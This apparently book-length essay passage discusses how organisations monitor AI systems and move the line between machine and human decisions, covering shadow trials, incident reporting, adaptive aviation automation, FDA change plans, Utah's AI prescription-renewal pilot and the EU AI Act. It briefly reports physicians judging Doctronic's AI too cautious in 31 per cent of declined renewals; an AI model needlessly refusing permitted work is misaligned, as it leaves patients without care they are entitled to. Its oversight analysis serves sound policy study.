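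The cleanest solution is to choose at random which cases follow the rule and then track everyone's outcomes, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did for two years. Random assignment is hard to justify when doctors already believe the alarm saves lives. A hospital can instead compare similar wards that adopt the system at different times, although other differences between the wards may affect the result.

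### Running in the shadows

In *shadow running*, nobody sees the AI's predictions, so they cannot affect the treatment or, through it, the outcome that would show whether they were right. Kwong and colleagues used this method in 2022 for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the shadow trial, which is no better than guessing.

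The researchers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected, and image format. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients. No child's care had depended on the faulty version.

Shadow running is also one of the few ways to discover that an operator has withheld too many decisions from AI. If people decide every case of some kind, incident reports won't show that the machine would have done better. The method can be reversed too. A hospital that has handed a category of cases to the machine can ask a doctor to judge a random sample without seeing the machine's answers, which keeps its figures on the doctor's performance up to date.

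A shadow trial does not show what people do with the program's answers. It is also less informative for a program that drives a car than for one that reads scans. If the program would have braked and the driver did not, nobody can observe what the cars behind would have done.

### Asking experts to check a sample

Expert reviewers can judge a case before its outcome is known, and can sometimes tell that a good outcome was luck. They need a random sample that includes cases nobody found suspicious. If they review only complaints and cases where the system had low confidence, they will miss high-confidence mistakes that nobody complained about.

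Reviewers also miss failures. If they recognise 60 per cent of them, they need to read about 50,000 cases, rather than 30,000, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questioned how much protection a token human check provides. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) gives his example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. The hospital cannot tell from the glance how often clinicians catch serious mistakes, but it could find out by planting a few cases with known errors among the real ones.

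AI reviewers might make large samples affordable. The FDA has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) gives the number of examinations as one million. If one report in 10,000 contained a serious mistake, a million would contain about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. But if the jury wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good reports, people would have to separate the real mistakes from about 10,000 false alarms. The jury might also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the reports.

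### How complete are incident reports?

#### Medical devices

Incident reports can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but only if someone notices the failure, suspects the AI and reports it. Two studies of the FDA's adverse event database suggest that this often does not happen. Babic and colleagues (2025) found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices, and a handful of products accounted for most of them. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices. About 25 per cent described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another 34 per cent did not contain enough information to tell.

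The reporting form is part of the problem. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the form offers only three categories of event: malfunction, injury and death. A model that works as its maker intended but gives a poor answer for an unusual patient has not obviously malfunctioned, and if a doctor catches the mistake, nobody has been hurt.

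Staff may not know that there is anything to report. In 2026 ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in healthcare quality, safety and compliance. In the past year, 31 per cent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and cannot give a national rate, but the share who were unsure is still worrying because it is these people's job to know about such errors. No central body counts them, and ECRI has extended its own reporting network to cover them.

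Recalls give a firmer record of confirmed problems. In 2025, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls may mean that makers and hospitals find faults quickly, or that the devices needed more testing before sale. The other 890 devices may still have faults that nobody has found.

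#### Automated vehicles

American rules for crashes are stricter. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious ones. The agency gets individual reports within days, but it cannot calculate a crash rate from them, because companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven.

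A company also can't report a crash until it learns of it. A robotaxi company watches its fleet closely, whereas a carmaker may not find out about a crash involving a privately owned car that lacks a data connection. Delays can be long even with a connection. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

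The order also covers only crashes. It doesn't require companies to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane without hitting anything, so regulators depend on cameras, complaints and companies' own disclosures to learn of these incidents.

A prompt report can still mislead. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car followed its rule for side impacts and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's DMV said it received the full video eleven days after the crash, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

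### Outside investigation

Outside investigators can find evidence that an operator has overlooked or left out. They can demand recordings, legally require people to answer questions and repeat tests under different assumptions, so they are better than any automated monitor at explaining why a rule was wrong. But they usually start after serious harm or persistent complaints. Federal investigators began to examine Waymo's school-bus fault about two months after the software update that caused it. MCAS had been in airline service for about 17 months before the first crash showed that its hazard classification was wrong.

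They also choose cases that have already attracted attention. A rule that causes a little harm in thousands of places may never produce an event dramatic enough to investigate. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before researchers at one of them, on their own initiative, published a large test of it.

### A national watch on medical AI

Ongoing surveillance could combine cases from many hospitals without waiting for a disaster. In September 2025 the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI medical devices perform in real use and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency is also researching methods to detect changes in the devices' inputs and monitor their outputs.

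On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Schabacker had mentioned the contract at a conference two weeks earlier, without giving its value, a timetable or hospital names. He described the work as developing an evaluation framework. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a more ambitious, nationwide system with public dashboards and independent reports based on 12 months of hospital data.

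ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, according to Yesil. If it starts collecting data only then, it will not have a full year of data until spring 2028. More than 1,600 devices are authorised, so many will be used in too few of the participating hospitals for a rare failure to be detected.

That is an argument for monitoring some devices more closely than others. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, recommends reserving extra monitoring for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to existing safety processes. This would save money, but someone would still have to classify the devices in advance. If they wrongly put a device in the low-risk group, it would not get the extra monitoring best able to reveal the mistake. Monitoring a small random sample of the supposedly safe devices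 would reduce that risk at modest cost.

A device also keeps running after a fault is found unless someone stops it. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before installing a device, who has the authority to intervene. One person may be able to override a single answer, but suspending the device across a ward, or deciding that it is safe to switch back on, may require someone else.

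## Should the line stay fixed or move during operation?

An operator who discovers that an assignment is wrong has to change it, but it is less clear whether the line between machine and human decisions should move routinely. A fixed line is predictable, so crews can train for it and auditors can compare what happened with what the rule required. But it goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. A moving line can be adjusted to new evidence, but people have to keep track of where it is, and it may move when nothing has changed.

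Suppose a hospital gives 100 cases a month to a machine and 100 to its doctors, then gives all its other cases the following month to whichever did better. The machine is right 94 per cent of the time and the doctors 92 per cent. The doctors will come out ahead by chance in about a quarter of months, and the hospital will move the line even though the machine is still more accurate. With 1,000 cases each, this would happen in only about 4 per cent of months.

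The hospital could instead keep its samples of 100 and switch cases to the doctors only when they lead by at least 5 points. This also cuts false switches to about 4 per cent of months. But if the machine's accuracy really fell to 88 per cent, the hospital would have only about a 45 per cent chance of reacting each month, so the average delay would be more than two months. Where the machine's mistakes are much worse than the doctors', the hospital should accept more false switches towards the doctors and demand stronger evidence before switching back.

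### Automation that responds to the pilot

In aviation, researchers have studied lines that move within minutes. In a 2024 review for the US Army, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With *static* automation, the division of work stays the same unless the pilot switches a mode on or off. With *adaptable* automation, the pilot can also adjust how much the machine does. *Adaptive* automation makes that adjustment itself. It might take over a task when the pilot is overloaded and return it when the pilot has too little to do.

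The trigger can be an event (such as the start of a new phase of flight), a drop in the pilot's performance, or a bodily sign of workload. To detect workload, researchers have used heart rhythms, eye movements and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

A 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy shows why a machine might hand work back to people. Volunteers did several simulated flight tasks while automation watched for engine faults and sometimes missed them. Some volunteers took over the watching for ten minutes in the middle of the session. When the automation resumed, these volunteers caught more of its failures than those who never took over. In a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley, performance on the main task depended more on how much of it was automated than on how long each automated period lasted, which suggests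 that timing is not the only factor.

Vogl and colleagues wanted to know what newer research had added. They found 2,555 records from 2014 to 2023, half of them duplicates, and narrowed these to 133 articles. They discarded 120 that only reviewed other work or proposed designs, leaving 13 they considered real applications.

Even that number is generous. By the review's own summaries, only one of the 13 clearly tested automation that took over work in response to a person's measured workload. In that 2016 study by Aricò and colleagues, an EEG signal switched on automated help for air traffic controllers in busy periods, which improved their performance and reduced their workload. Several of the others tested something related:

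- A display that adapted to the phase of flight reduced pilots' workload, especially during take-off and landing.
- A system used EEG to predict when a pilot was about to miss an audible alarm.
- Displays that predicted what the automation would do next reduced pilots' confusion and surprise.
- In a simulated lunar landing, people detected failures better when failures were frequent, whatever the level of automation.

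Vogl and colleagues derive ten recommendations from these studies, including that pilots should always be able to override the automation and that displays should be simple and put critical information first. The recommendations are sensible, but the review doesn't report how large the benefits are or how much harm an unexpected switch does, so it is better evidence of what designers want to build than of how well it works.

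Adaptive automation changes mode without a command, and pilots are especially likely to miss such changes. These changes also tend to happen when the pilot is busiest and least able to notice them. Adaptable automation avoids the surprise but gives an overloaded pilot the extra job of adjusting it.

A workload trigger can also make the automation switch on and off repeatedly. When high workload switches the automation on, workload falls and the automation switches off, which makes workload rise again. Designers can prevent this by setting the level for switching off well below the level for switching on, or by requiring a minimum time between switches, but both make the automation slower to respond.

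### A weight instead of a switch

An organisation could give the machine's advice more or less weight instead of moving a decision entirely to the machine or the person. Dixon (2026) proposes a policy for doing this in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*. The organisation needs a *reference process*, an independently tested way of making the same decision. The AI's weight ranges from 0, where the organisation ignores its advice, to 1, where the organisation follows it completely. If the AI recommends holding 80 per cent of a fund in shares, the reference process recommends 40 per cent, and the AI has a weight of 0.25, the fund holds 50 per cent.

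To choose the weight, the policy first estimates the hidden conditions the organisation is working in, such as whether the market is calm or in crisis. It starts from its previous estimate, allows for the chance that conditions have changed, and updates the result with the AI's latest evidence using Bayes' rule.

Suppose the policy's estimate of the chance of a crisis was 10 per cent yesterday. A calm market has a 5 per cent chance of turning into a crisis overnight, and a crisis has a 20 per cent chance of ending. Before any new evidence, today's chance of a crisis is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 12.5 per cent. The AI now reports evidence that favours a crisis by 70 to 30. The updated chance is 0.7 × 0.125 / (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875), or only 25 per cent, because the earlier estimate limits the effect of a single alarming report.

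Dixon then calculates *Belief-at-Risk*, H × (1 + D) × C, where H is how uncertain the estimate is, from 0 to 1, D is how much it has changed since last time, and C is the expected loss. If a crisis counts as a loss of 1 and a calm market as 0, Belief-at-Risk in this example rises from about 0.05 to 0.22. The policy picks the weight with the best expected long-run result after penalties for financial risk, for departing from the reference process, for intervening, and for giving the AI weight while Belief-at-Risk is high. A cautious organisation can increase that last penalty without changing the AI.

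Oddly, the formula could loosen this restraint on the AI in the middle of a crisis. If the policy assigned a 99 per cent probability to a crisis and its estimate had settled, H would be close to zero and Belief-at-Risk would drop to about 0.08. Loosening the restraint makes sense if the aim is only to limit action on uncertain beliefs, and the other penalties may still hold the AI back. Dixon accepts that other formulas could replace this one.

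Dixon first tested the policy on simulated markets, with 500 runs for each kind of AI in the main simulation. Dixon then tested it on historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. No organisation gave the policy control of live decisions.

| Simulated AI | Yearly growth, reference process alone | AI alone | Policy's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
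| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile AI, the policy limited the average worst fall in value to 12.5 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the AI alone. But with the perfect AI, it captured only a third of the available gain.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones, such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold. The policy scored best for three of the four kinds of AI. For the fourth, which was always poor, a rule that quickly reverted to the reference process scored best. But the score measured much the same things that the policy was designed to maximise. On average, the policy's risk-adjusted investment returns only tied for first with those of the confidence threshold.

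The historical test is more worrying. As Dixon restored the AI's degraded evidence to its original quality, the policy raised the AI's average weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to how much it varies, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. One stretch of history may be unusual, but an operator would want to know why the results got worse before using the policy.

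The method also works better for decisions that can be made by degrees. A fund can move a quarter of the way towards the AI's recommendation, but a doctor must either issue a prescription or not, and a car must either change lanes or stay in its own. For these all-or-nothing decisions, the operator could instead give the AI a share of the cases, but would again have to choose which ones.

### Changes approved in advance

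Regulators usually move lines more slowly. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* with a medical device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

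For example, the maker of a program that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version falls short, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change the plan does not cover, such as using the program on children for the first time, may need a new review.

This is a compromise between the two positions, because the device changes but the rule for changing it stays fixed. The maker can respond to distribution shift in months, but can't change the device however it likes. However, a plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw, and it mainly permits updates rather than requiring them. If a hospital's patients change, somebody still has to notice and the maker still has to choose to act. The FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before sale in return for more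 monitoring afterwards has the same weakness, unless the monitoring results can force a change.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Another slow method is staged release, in which people check the machine's first decisions before it acts alone. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. State law did not allow an AI to renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that officials waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

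The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. It lets the AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug, but the AI may not start a treatment or change a dose. The AI checks the patient's identity, the label on the bottle and a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and passes doubtful cases to a physician.

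The agreement lists 192 drugs, although news reports give 190 or 191. The list excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injections. The list includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. A doctor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) objected that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
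|---|---|---|
| One | the first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | the next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | all later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Other accounts of the phases differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) repeats a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make the first phase much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks 10 per cent of cases. The signed terms place a 10 per cent check in phase three, but the state can amend the plan in writing, so the rules may have changed.

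#### Early results

After seven months the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew.

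The 97 per cent figure is biased upward because only renewals that the first physician had questioned got a second review, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send a sample of the approved renewals to a second physician. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's presentation of early data includes a more useful comparison, which found that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

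About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. The absence of incidents is only mildly reassuring, because even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be slightly over 1 per cent.

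#### What would count as passing?

The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, sets them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second.

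Neither Doctronic's 91 per cent nor its 97 per cent would pass either test. That does not show its AI is unsafe, since a physician who asks for more information has not necessarily found a mistake. But without a pass mark fixed beforehand, the company and the state can decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough.

Doctors' organisations doubt that any renewal is routine. The Utah Medical Board (2026) complained in April that the state had not consulted it, argued that each renewal needs a clinical reassessment, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians opposed letting the AI act alone without independently validated evidence. The state's reply addresses the objection to phase one but not to the later phases. Requiring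 the evidence the College asks for before moving from one phase to the next seems reasonable.

Utah has meanwhile widened the programme, adding three more pilots in October 2026 for acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In the acne pilot, an AI from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, who considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI soon leads to many more. The stages within each pilot do not prevent this, because each new pilot moves the line again.

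### When the law reclassifies a system

The European Union's AI Act sets its line by use, listing high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the list. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and, before selling a system, assess whether it complies.

The European Commission can amend the list, within limits, without a new law. It can add a use in one of the eight areas if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed, but adding a new area requires legislation. It can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has to consider once a year whether the list needs changing, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block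 an amendment.

A system can also change category. A company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk system's maker, even if another company built the chatbot. A system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its maker specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change plans work in much the same way.

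The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on sale before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives them a reason not to improve an old system that needs it.

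### Moving the line back

All these methods need a measurable trigger, which the slower ones often lack. Utah's agreement with Legion Health has one, while its agreement with Doctronic leaves the decision to judgement. A yearly review of the EU's list, or an AI developer's periodic risk report, guarantees that somebody will look at the evidence but not that any particular finding will lead to a change.

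Somebody needs the power to tighten the rule as well as loosen it. Staged release can easily become a one-way process, because each completed phase removes some checking and the plan contains no step for restoring it. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, and it has taken the milder step of shortening the drug list. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the state removed several drugs after safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, while the state's own presentation mentions one drug. The heart drug was probably flecainide, the only drug the original list included solely for arrhythmia. Removing it left the rest of the pilot running. An operator is more likely to tighten a rule promptly if it can do so one drug, road or ward at a time.

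Utah's arrangement is weakest on notice. Before the AI proceeds with a renewal request, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and where to complain. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI. But Doctronic does not have to disclose which phase the pilot is in, so a patient may not know whether a physician will check the renewal before the pharmacy fills it. In phase one, a patient who forgets to mention a new ulcer has a physician as a second safeguard. By phase three, usually only the pharmacist remains, and the patient has had no warning that a complete answer now matters more.
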